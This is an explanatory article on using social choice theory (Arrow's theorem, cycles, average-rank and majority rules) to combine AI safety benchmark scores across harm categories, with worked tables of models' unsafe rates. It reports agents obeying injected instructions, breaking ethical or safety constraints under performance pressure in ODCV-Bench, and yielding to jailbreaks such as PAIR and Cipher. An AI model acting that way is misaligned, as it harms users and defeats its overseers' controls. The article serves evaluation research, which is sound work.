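# Aggregating AI Safety Results Across Harm Categories: Social Choice Limits and Pareto Orderings

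## From category results to one safety ranking

An AI safety suite is a collection of tests that measure how often a language model, or an agent built on one, does something harmful. Most suites cover several kinds of harm, called harm categories, and score each one separately. One test may check whether a model helps a user commit fraud, another whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email. Models that do well in one category often do badly in another, yet buyers, regulators and the press want to know which model is safer overall. Combining category scores into one ranking resembles combining ballots into an election result, which social choice theory studies. The field's best-known result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950, shows that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

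A safety benchmark suite produces a table with models as rows and harm categories as columns. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) introduced a suite of five benchmarks covering six risk categories (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception) and ran it on 24 models. AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories and 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

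### What the table measures

The usual entry is an unsafe rate, the share of a model's responses or runs in a category that the test's judge (a person, a fixed rule or another language model) marks as unsafe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, use such pass-or-fail shares as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, so an unsafe rate usually counts mild and grave lapses equally. Yu and colleagues also object to calling an unsafe rate a probability and prefer "observed frequency". A rate of 0.10 means that one test prompt in ten drew an unsafe response, but it doesn't measure how often real users send prompts like these.

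The mix of test cases also affects the rate. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of how agents act in risky situations, separates cases where the agent can do what the user wants safely from cases where it cannot. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5.4–7.4% of the first kind and 26.8–40.0% of the second. Adding more cases of the second kind would raise the overall rate for each of these models without any change in the models themselves.

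The columns are also a choice. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HarmBench, a HELM Safety dataset that mixes direct harmful requests, harmful requests set inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The paper fits statistical models that predict which of 81 language models pass which items. With a single underlying ability for each language model, the best prediction error on held-out responses (log-loss, lower is better) was 0.322. With a separate ability for each of the three kinds of request, the error fell to 0.258. The copyright ability differed most from the others, probably because reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorized and not on whether it judges the request harmful.

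The 81 models cluster by developer, and two language models served as judges, so the number of abilities remains uncertain. Whatever that number is, a single column may combine several abilities, and a suite that splits one kind of harm into two columns usually gives that harm more weight in any merged result.

### A ranking, a partial order or a profile

A publisher can present the table in three ways. A single ranking places every model above, below or level with every other. HELM Safety supports a single ranking because it gives each model one score, a normalized mean over its five benchmarks. A partial order ranks some pairs of models consistently and may leave other pairs unranked. The standard example is Pareto dominance, which places model A above model B only when A is at least as safe in every category and safer in at least one. A category profile lists one model's result in each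 category without combining them.

Some publishers report results in more than one form. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test suite for agents, reports an average attack success rate for each model, with the Claude models below 40% and a middle group of five models around 50%. It also includes a grid of 12 models by 16 risk subcategories.

Stewart and colleagues point out that two models with the same average can differ sharply on a specific behavior. *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, found uneven results for Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. On sexual content, it scored 0.65 for recognizing the risk and 0.58 for the safety of the consequences (higher is better), ahead of several closed-source models, but it struggled with privacy violations. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a list of separate metrics its main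 output, arguing that any aggregate fixes a weighting of errors and assumes a share of unsafe items. An aggregate score can therefore favor permissive models when most test items are safe and cautious models when most are unsafe.

A ranking is the fastest way for a buyer to choose one model, but a profile is more useful when buyers have different concerns. For example, a company whose agent reads strangers' emails has more reason to worry about prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in the data that an agent reads) than a company whose model drafts internal memos. MLCommons provides both. Its page *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* presents the overall grade, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, as a summary. The separate hazard grades show each system's strengths and weaknesses and support targeted improvement. The page also warns readers not to rely on the benchmark alone.

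A regulator, by contrast, decides whether a single model is acceptable for the market, and can do so without comparing it with others. Yu and colleagues note that safety engineers express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. The nearest counterpart for a safety suite is a limit on the unsafe rate in each category, and the regulator needs the model's profile to apply it. A ranking could mislead the regulator, because the top-ranked model may still exceed a limit.

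Researchers and developers who track progress mostly compare a model with its own predecessor. MLCommons' *Technical Users* recommends standardized metrics for measuring improvement and for noticing when tuning has made a model less safe. A single score is easy to chart, but it can improve while one category gets worse. A partial order is stricter, ranking the new version above the old one only if it is no worse in any category. Often neither version will rank above the other, and the developer then has to look at the individual categories.

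### Ordinal and cardinal aggregation

A single ranking requires a rule for combining the category results. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, and divide the rules into cardinal and ordinal.

Cardinal aggregation uses the sizes of the scores. Its usual form is the average. If $s_{ij}$ is the unsafe rate of model $i$ in category $j$, and there are $n$ categories, the model's overall score is

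$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij},$$

and the model with the lowest average comes out safest. Ordinal aggregation uses only the order of the models within each category. A common form counts how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival in a randomly chosen category. Zhang and Hardt class HELM, the general evaluation framework from the Stanford center that also produced HELM Safety, as ordinal for this reason, whereas HELM Safety itself takes a mean. The mean is the more usual choice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, call it the prevailing approach in benchmarking, and they observe that it presupposes a meaningful scale of differences.

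The families of rules can rank the same models differently. In an invented example, model A has an unsafe rate of 0.02 in misuse and 0.30 in prompt injection, while model B has rates of 0.06 and 0.20. An ordinal rule that treats the categories equally gives a tie, because each model is safer in one category. Averaging the rates gives 0.16 for A and 0.13 for B, so B ranks as safer.

Now suppose the suite's designers replace the misuse test with a harder one that draws five times as many unsafe responses from both models. The misuse rates become 0.10 and 0.30, and the averages become 0.20 and 0.25, so A is now safer by this measure. Each category still ranks the two models in the same order as before, so the ordinal result is still a tie.

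That steadiness also means an ordinal rule can miss large differences between models. If A's rate of falling for prompt injection attacks rose from 0.30 to 0.90, the rule would still report a tie between A and a model with a rate of 0.20.

### Eleven models and four tests

Real results are messier than the invented pair. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran twelve models on four agent-safety tests and published the rates in May 2026. Each test can stand in for a harm category, with some strain:

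- AgentHarm covers misuse. A user asks the agent outright to carry out a harmful task of several steps, such as fraud or cybercrime.
- AgentDojo covers prompt injection in simulated settings such as banking, Slack and travel booking. The rate is the share of attacks that succeed.
- InjecAgent also covers prompt injection. Half of the 50 cases that Li and colleagues used aim at direct harm and half at stealing data.
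- ODCV-Bench covers misalignment under pressure. It puts an agent in 40 work scenarios in which hitting a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint, and it runs each scenario in two versions.

The table gives the unsafe rates, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. It omits the twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, because rate limits kept Li and colleagues from completing its AgentHarm run.

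| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 (0.01–0.13) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 (0.01–0.13) | 0.50 (0.43–0.56) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.36 (0.26–0.47) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.12 (0.06–0.20) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) | 1.00 (0.98–1.00) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.45 (0.35–0.56) |
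| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 (0.02–0.16) | 0.55 (0.49–0.61) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 (0.04–0.21) | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.39 (0.29–0.50) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 (0.06–0.24) | 0.89 (0.85–0.92) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.35 (0.25–0.46) |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 (0.06–0.24) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.25 (0.17–0.35) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 (0.08–0.29) | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.36 (0.27–0.47) |
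| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 (0.11–0.33) | 0.97 (0.94–0.98) | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.30 (0.21–0.41) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 (0.60–0.84) | 0.40 (0.34–0.46) | 0.02 (0.00–0.10) | 0.67 (0.56–0.76) |

The four tests rank the models differently, and Li and colleagues found that the rankings agreed no more than expected by chance (a concordance of 0.10, where 1 is full agreement).

The AgentHarm column rests on only 50 items per model, so the gap between rates of 0.04 and 0.06 is a single response. The intervals of the first ten models all overlap in that column, and only Grok 4.20's is separate from the rest. GPT-5.4 also judged every AgentHarm run, including its own, and it is tied for the lowest rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias. ODCV-Bench guards against this bias by using four judges and dropping a judge's score when the model being tested belongs to that judge's family.

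In the InjecAgent column, ten of the eleven models score zero, and Grok 4.20's 0.02 is one case out of 50. Li and colleagues had chosen the stronger of two attack settings because the weaker one left most models near zero. In an equal average of the four columns, Grok's one case adds 0.005 to its overall score (calculated from the published rates), but under an ordinal rule it puts Grok alone in last place for the category.

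AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, so an equal average over the four columns gives that harm half the weight. Yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score 1.00 on AgentDojo and 0.00 on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues regard the 1.00 as genuine because, they argue, these highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and because the models rank similarly across AgentDojo's well-populated settings. The similarity seems weaker evidence than they suggest, since a scoring fault common to all the settings would also produce it. The AgentDojo intervals may also be a little too narrow. They are calculated as if each model had 250 cases, 50 from each of five settings, but only five models finished the last setting.

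ODCV-Bench has a smaller ambiguity. In the text, a run counts as misaligned if its median severity score is above 3, but in the table caption, a score of 3 is enough. The text also says that scores of 1 and 2 do not count, which fits the caption better.

The tests also differ in what they call unsafe. AgentHarm scores the outcome of a whole task against human-written rubrics, AgentDojo and InjecAgent use rules to check whether the agent took a particular action, and ODCV-Bench uses language models to grade how severely an agent broke its constraints. A rate of 0.40 therefore means different things in different columns, which matters a great deal for cardinal aggregation rules and hardly at all for ordinal ones. Li and colleagues declined to combine the four tests into a leaderboard. Their table is useful for illustrating the arithmetic because its columns conflict, but a ranking calculated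 from it does not show which model is safest.

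## Arrow's theorem with harm categories as voters

A publisher who wants a leaderboard has to merge tests like the four that Li and colleagues left separate. In the election analogy, each harm category is a voter that ranks the models from safest to least safe, and the leaderboard is the result. *Metritocracy* (2025), a paper on choosing a few metrics to represent a larger set, describes a surge of recent work that treats benchmarks as voters.

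A harm category has no interests to protect and can't vote strategically, so some reasons for wanting a fair voting rule don't carry over to safety suites. Arrow's theorem still applies because it uses only the rankings.

### A cycle among three models

Pairwise majority is the rule most people would try first. It places model A above model B when more categories favor A than favor B. These invented unsafe rates show how it can fail:

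| Category | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | A, B, C |
| Prompt injection | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | B, C, A |
| Deception | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | C, A, B |

Model A is safer than B in misuse and deception, so A ranks above B. Model B is safer than C in misuse and prompt injection, so B ranks above C. That should put A above C, but C is safer than A in prompt injection and deception. The majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all of them. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

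If a buyer compares models two at a time and keeps the winner, a cycle would make the final choice depend on which pair the buyer compares first. If the buyer starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If the buyer starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If the buyer starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. This way of choosing lacks path independence, a property the economist Charles Plott defined in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

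Cycles also occur in real benchmark data. Gordienko and colleagues used three metrics as voters (accuracy, running time and output length) on the formal logic questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They then searched different triples of accuracy and efficiency metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This search shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often a publisher with a fixed set of metrics would get one. The metrics also measure accuracy and efficiency, not kinds of harm.

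### Arrow's conditions

Condorcet's example counts against one rule, and another rule might do better. Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them, rather than testing rules one by one.

Arrow's framework starts from a fixed set of models and a fixed list of categories. Each category supplies a ranking of the models, with ties allowed, and the rule turns the whole pattern of category rankings into one overall result. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the conditions in their modern form. With categories in place of people, they are:

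- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible pattern of category rankings.
- Complete and transitive output: the result is always a ranking. It places any two models in order or level with each other, and if x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
- Weak Pareto: if x is strictly safer than y in every category, x ranks strictly above y.
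- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if two patterns agree, category by category, on how x compares with y, the rule gives x and y the same overall order in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no category whose strict order of two models always becomes the overall order, whatever the other categories show.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more models. With two models, pairwise majority meets them all as long as there are at least three categories.

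Universal domain is demanding even for small suites. Three models can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so a suite with three categories has 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 possible patterns of rankings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia warns about a faulty version of IIA that compares two patterns of results only by whether x is at least as safe as y in each category, and so treats a tie the same as a win for x. Suppose a publisher ranks an established model above a newcomer when the two tie in every category, but ranks the newcomer first when it is safer in every category. This sensible policy satisfies IIA but violates the faulty version. The difference matters in safety testing because ties can be common, as they are on InjecAgent.

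### Why no rule meets them all

The proof takes a rule that meets every condition other than non-dictatorship and shows that some category must be a dictator. Zhang and Hardt's version, in an appendix, has two slips. They use "decisive" for two different properties, and in one step they conclude that z ranks above y where the argument needs x above z. The outline below corrects both.

A group of categories is decisive if, for every pair x and y, x ranks above y whenever x is strictly safer in every category in the group, regardless of the results in other categories. A dictator is a single category that is decisive on its own. A group is weakly decisive for x over y if x ranks above y whenever x is safer in every category in the group and y is safer in every category outside it.

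A group that is weakly decisive for a single pair is decisive for all pairs. To see why, suppose the group is weakly decisive for x over y. Take a third model z and any pattern in which x is safer than z throughout the group. Under IIA, moving y up or down in the category rankings can't change the overall order of x and z, and universal domain guarantees that the rule still gives a result. So move y between x and z in the group's categories, and above both of them in all the other categories. Three things follow:

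1. The group shows x safer than y and every other category shows the reverse, so x ranks above y.
2. Every category shows y safer than z, so weak Pareto places y above z.
3. By transitivity, x ranks above z.

Since the move did not change how any category ranks x against z, x must also rank above z overall in the original pattern. The group is therefore decisive for x over z. A similar move, with x between z and y in the group's categories and below both in the others, shows that the group is decisive for z over y. Repeating these moves shows that the group is decisive for every pair of models.

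The next step shrinks the group. Take a decisive group with at least two categories, split it into two parts, and consider this pattern:

| Categories | Order, safest first |
|---|---|
| One part of the group | x, y, z |
| The other part | z, x, y |
| All categories outside the group | y, z, x |

This is Condorcet's pattern again. Throughout the group, x is safer than y, so x ranks above y. The overall result must also order x and z. If x ranks above z, the part in the top row prevails alone, because z is safer than x everywhere else. Otherwise z ranks at least level with x, and therefore above y. The part in the middle row then prevails alone, because y is safer than z everywhere else. By IIA, the same part prevails in every pattern with the same comparisons of that pair, so it is weakly decisive and therefore decisive.

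Weak Pareto makes the full set of categories decisive. Splitting a decisive set always leaves a smaller decisive set. Because a suite has finitely many categories, repeated splitting ends with a single decisive category. With four categories, this takes at most three splits.

Most rules in use avoid dictatorship by violating another of Arrow's conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply that published leaderboards have hidden dictators. The average-rank rule violates IIA, for instance, and pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking.

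### The version for benchmarks

Arrow's theorem holds the candidates fixed and lets the voters' opinions vary. In a safety suite, the candidates vary instead, because new models arrive every month, while a released model's unsafe rate on a given test barely changes apart from sampling noise.

In Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and Hardt's paper, the list of models varies instead. The theorem states that no ordinal benchmark can meet all of non-dictatorship, Pareto efficiency (the same as weak Pareto), IIA and universality. Here x and y are positions in a list, which different models can fill. Universality requires that the benchmark have at least three tasks, accept every finite list of three or more models, and be able to produce every logically possible table of ranks from some list. Two tasks would be enough for the proof, and Gordienko and colleagues state Arrow's theorem for two or more metrics.

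The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar idea, in which x, y and z are labels for changing alternatives, and advises against it because it would make some later results in social choice theory meaningless. That objection seems weaker for leaderboards, where the entrants do change. But this reading makes universality a claim about which models could exist. If every model that resists prompt injection also refused to help with fraud, some tables of ranks would never arise. Zhang and Hardt accept that nobody can check universality directly.

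Their form of IIA is also more demanding than Arrow's. In Li and colleagues' table, Claude Opus 4.6 is safer than GPT-OSS-120B on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, less safe on AgentDojo, and tied on InjecAgent. Minimax M2.7 compares with Qwen 3.5 35B in the same way. If each pair fills the same two positions in its list, the benchmark must order both pairs alike. But the sizes of the gaps differ. Claude is 0.50 worse on AgentDojo and 0.27 better on ODCV-Bench, while Minimax is 0.13 worse and 0.01 better (calculated from the published rates). An evaluator could reasonably want Claude above GPT-OSS-120B and Minimax below Qwen, but no ordinal benchmark that satisfies this form of IIA can produce both rankings.

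Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure of IIA with nine tasks and the mean win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Models 1, 2 and 3 are joined by a newcomer, model 4:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Before the newcomer arrives, models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each and model 3 has seven. The newcomer loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on only six. Model 2 therefore rises to 19 wins and model 1 to 16, and the tie is gone, although no task has changed its order of the original three models. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but a count gives 16. The ranking is the same.)

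### Which conditions a safety evaluator should want

Arrow defended **universal domain** by arguing that a rule has to be ready before anyone knows the voters' preferences. A safety publisher is in much the same position, since a rule fixed today will have to handle models that don't exist yet. Gordienko and colleagues nevertheless call the condition unreasonable for benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways and often trade off against each other.

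This helps some safety suites more than others. Tests that all measure willingness to help with crime may well rank models similarly, but Li and colleagues' tests agreed no more than chance would produce, so their table shows little sign of the regularity needed to escape the theorem. Ruling out a few odd patterns of rankings isn't enough, because a typical proof needs only that every pattern can occur for some set of three alternatives, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia.

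**Complete and transitive output.** A buyer who has to pick one model has good reason to want transitivity, as the cycle among A, B and C showed. Completeness is harder to defend, since a regulator who sets a limit for each category does not need to rank every pair of models.

Transitivity can be relaxed so that only strict preferences have to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining conditions then lead to an oligarchy, a group of voters whose unanimous strict preference always prevails and each of whom can block any result that goes against their own strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds this unpromising for societies. It seems more attractive for a safety suite, because a publisher could give every category a veto and never rank a model above one that is safer in some category. This would produce many ties, but tied models would not necessarily be equally safe.

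**Weak Pareto.** An evaluator should want a model that is safer in every category to rank higher, at least where the differences are larger than the noise. But this condition decides none of the 55 pairs in the eleven-model table (checked from the published rates). Ten models tie on InjecAgent, so none of those ten is strictly safer than another in every category. Grok 4.20 has the lowest rate on AgentDojo and the highest on the other three tests, so no pair that includes it has one model safer in every category. Pareto dominance, which allows ties in some categories, ranks more pairs.

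**Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA)** matters in practice because adding a weak model shouldn't reorder the leaders. On MMLU's world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. A developer whose model was close to a rival's could exploit this by releasing a variant that pushes the rival down.

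The political scientist Gerry Mackie has argued that the word "irrelevant" in IIA is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would require that society's ranking of Bush and Gore not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Similarly, if eight models fall between A and B on prompt injection and none do on misuse, that is some evidence that the gap between A and B is larger on prompt injection. An ordinal rule that satisfies IIA cannot use that evidence. This seems a weak reason to give up IIA when the publisher has the unsafe rates, which show the size of the gap without depending on which other models were tested.

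**Non-dictatorship.** A dictator is objectionable in politics because other people's wishes count for nothing, but harm categories have no wishes. An evaluator might reasonably decide that no improvement on harassment can make up for more help with biological weapons. A rule that ranks models by the most important category and uses the next category only to break ties, which philosophers call a serial dictatorship, meets all of Arrow's other conditions.

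Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, discusses this kind of rule for choosing between scientific theories and raises two problems that also arise in the eleven-model table. First, the rule needs a full order of priority among the criteria. If AgentHarm comes first, the next criterion has to break a tie between GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which share the lowest rate, 0.04. Using AgentDojo would make Qwen 3.5 Plus the safest model, and using ODCV-Bench would make it GPT-5.4. Second, noise can decide the ranking. Three models are a single response behind the leaders on AgentHarm, and under this rule no result on the other tests could make up for it. Putting AgentDojo first would be worse, because Grok 4.20 would then rank as the safest model.

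A category is a dictator in Arrow's sense only if its order prevails in every pattern the rule covers, so matching the final ranking in some patterns is not enough. If the rule covers only a few patterns, even a category that always sides with the majority can meet this definition, which is not a problem.

### The same dispute over theories and evidence

Okasha's article began a debate among philosophers of science similar to the one about benchmarks. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists have no neutral algorithm for choosing between rival theories. They share criteria (accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness) but may weight them differently, so Kuhn thought that many algorithms were equally acceptable. Okasha treated the criteria as voters and the theories as candidates, found Arrow's conditions plausible for theory choice, and concluded that there may be no acceptable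 algorithm at all.

A safety publisher with many good rules to choose from can pick one, state its weights and defend them, but being open about the choice doesn't solve the problem if no rule is acceptable.

Okasha considered several ways to avoid Arrow's theorem and found most of them weak. The theorem doesn't apply when scientists choose between only two theories, as they often do, but many choices involve more. It also doesn't apply when a developer compares each new model only with its predecessor, but it does once three versions must be ranked. Choosing only the best option, instead of producing a full ranking, doesn't help much either, because similar impossibility results hold under fairly mild consistency requirements. Okasha preferred Amartya Sen's idea of giving the rule richer information than rankings.

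Michael Morreau replied to Okasha in 2015 that universal domain is the wrong condition for theories, because Kuhn's criteria can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. The simplicity of Copernicus's astronomy, for example, is fixed, so no one needs a rule for the case in which it is far more complicated. Susan Hurley had made a similar argument about moral values in 1985: a person can change how they rank fixed alternatives, but a criterion's ranking of them can't change. Okasha later published an answer to his critics.

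The objection is strong for a finished safety table, because once the eleven models have been tested, the only pattern to merge is the one in the table. It is weaker against Zhang and Hardt's version, in which new patterns come from new models and not from changed test results for old ones.

Impossibility results may apply even to a single table. Some theorems replace IIA with single-profile neutrality, which requires the rule to order two pairs of alternatives the same way if they show the same comparisons within one pattern. Morreau showed in 2014 that theorems of this type might sometimes apply to theory choice. But neutrality is easy to reject for safety suites, because it would force a publisher to order Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B the same way as Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3.5 35B, even though the gaps in the first pair are very different from those in the second.

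Other replies question Okasha's picture of rationality or his diagnosis of the problem. Bradley's *Rational theory choice* (2013) argues that a more nuanced view of what scientific rationality requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees that the theorem reflects a shortage of information but denies that the shortage lies in the rule's input. Stegenga's *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015) doubts that Sen's richer information is available for theories. The same doubt applies to safety scores, since the tests define unsafe behavior differently.

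Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, discuss the ambiguity of the criteria. Okasha had set this problem aside, arguing that an ambiguous criterion can always be divided into clearer ones, though this makes weighting harder. Safety suites face the same tradeoff. Splitting HarmBench into its three kinds of request would make each column clearer, but the publisher would have to choose three weights instead of one.

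Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, brings grades into the debate. A ranking records only the order of two models, while grades also show whether the lower one is "acceptable" or "terrible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, ranking by the median grade meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of voters is odd. AILuminate already grades hazards separately, so the method would be easy to try. It would suit safety badly, though, because a model graded Excellent in two categories and Poor in a third has a median of Excellent. The method also needs grades that mean the same thing in every category. If the thresholds differ widely, a result closely related to Arrow's theorem applies.

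The argument over evidence is closer to the problem of a safety suite, because test results are evidence. In 2013 Stegenga argued that Arrow's theorem limits how far anyone can merge evidence of several kinds. Eleonora Cresto and Diego Tajer replied in 2020 by appealing to confirmational holism, the view that evidence bears on whole bodies of claims and not on single hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that holism blocks Stegenga's argument by limiting the patterns that can arise. Whether the results of separate harm tests are similarly linked is an empirical question, and the near-random agreement that Li and colleagues found is not encouraging.

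A publisher who wants neither a leading category nor a ranking that shifts when a new model joins has three options. The first is to restrict the patterns of category rankings allowed, for example to cases where the number of categories is odd and each category's ranking has a single peak along one shared ordering of the models. Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that Condorcet's pattern lacks this single-peaked structure. The second is to use the sizes of the scores, as Sen's extension of Arrow's framework allows, if gaps in one category are comparable with gaps in another. The third is to give up a complete ranking and leave some pairs of models unranked.

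## Ranking by average rank or by majority of categories

The average-rank rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and pairwise majority can fail to produce a ranking. Pairwise majority avoids both problems if the category rankings are regular enough, and a few safety tables have such regularities.

### Average rank and mean win rate

The average-rank rule ranks the models in each category, with 1 for the safest, and orders them by their average rank. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy. The rule is also known as the Borda count, after an 18th-century version that awards points. With $m$ models, the safest in a category gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$, and the last gets none.

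Mean win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals. Zhang and Hardt define it, for $m$ models and $n$ tasks, as

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(r_{ik} < r_{jk}),$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the rank of model $i$ in task $k$, and $I$ is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Without ties, a model at rank $r$ beats $m-r$ rivals, so the mean win rate equals $(m-\bar{r}_i)/m$, where $\bar{r}_i$ is the average rank. The two rules then order the models identically.

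Both rules violate IIA. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, the arrival of model 4 broke the tie between models 1 and 2.

The same failure occurs in Li and colleagues' results for eleven models. This table converts their unsafe rates to ranks and adds them up, first with all eleven models and then without Qwen 3.5 35B (calculated from the published rates):

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench | Rank sum | Sum without Qwen 3.5 35B |
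|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 18.5 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 2 | 19 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 20.5 | 19 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9 | 23 | 21.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 23.5 | 22 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 7.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 25 | 23.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 27 | – |
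| Kimi K2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 27 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 29.5 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 34 | 31 |

GPT-OSS-20B leads GPT-5.4 by half a point when the table includes Qwen 3.5 35B and trails it by half a point when it doesn't. Qwen 3.5 35B is safer than GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo (0.76 against 1.00) but is not safer than GPT-OSS-20B on any test. Removing it therefore moves GPT-5.4 up one place on AgentDojo and doesn't change GPT-OSS-20B's place on any test. A buyer choosing between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.4 would get a different answer depending on whether Qwen 3.5 35B was included, even if they never considered buying it.

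The way ties are counted can change the ranking. Zhang and Hardt's formula counts only outright wins, which puts GPT-OSS-20B ahead of GPT-5.4 by 20 to 19. If a tie counts as a win for both models, they are level. Grok 4.20 comes last by average rank, but Gemini 3.1 Pro comes last by outright wins, with 8 to Grok's 10. A publisher whose tests produce many zeros should state how it counts ties.

### Majority of categories

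Pairwise majority orders two models using only their own results, so adding a model can't change the order of an existing pair. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. Among Zhang and Hardt's original three models, model 1 beats model 2 on six of nine tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five. The average-rank rule ties models 1 and 2 and places model 3 last, so its ranking doesn't show the cycle.

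In the eleven-model table, 51 of the 55 pairs have a majority winner, and the other four are ties (calculated from the published rates, skipping any category in which the two models tie). The 51 wins contain no cycle, but the ties are inconsistent:

- Qwen 3.5 Plus ties with GPT-5.4, because it is safer on AgentDojo and less safe on ODCV-Bench.
- GPT-5.4 ties with Claude Opus 4.6, because it is safer on AgentHarm and less safe on ODCV-Bench.
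- Qwen 3.5 Plus beats Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentHarm and AgentDojo and loses only on ODCV-Bench.

If GPT-5.4 ties with both models, a ranking must also tie those two models with each other. Pairwise majority places one above the other, so it fails Arrow's requirement of a complete and transitive result here, even though there is no cycle.

GPT-5.4 beats GPT-OSS-20B by two tests to one, whichever other models are included. The win is weak, because GPT-5.4 leads by only one response out of 50 on AgentHarm and by 0.09 on ODCV-Bench, while it trails by 0.45 on AgentDojo. Pairwise majority counts each test equally, regardless of the margin.

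Real safety data also contain cycles. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety, security and privacy, tested models against three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts built to get past a model's safeguards. Higher scores are better:

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 |
| GPT-20B | 72.00 | 99.64 | 91.37 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.00 | 99.10 | 97.12 |

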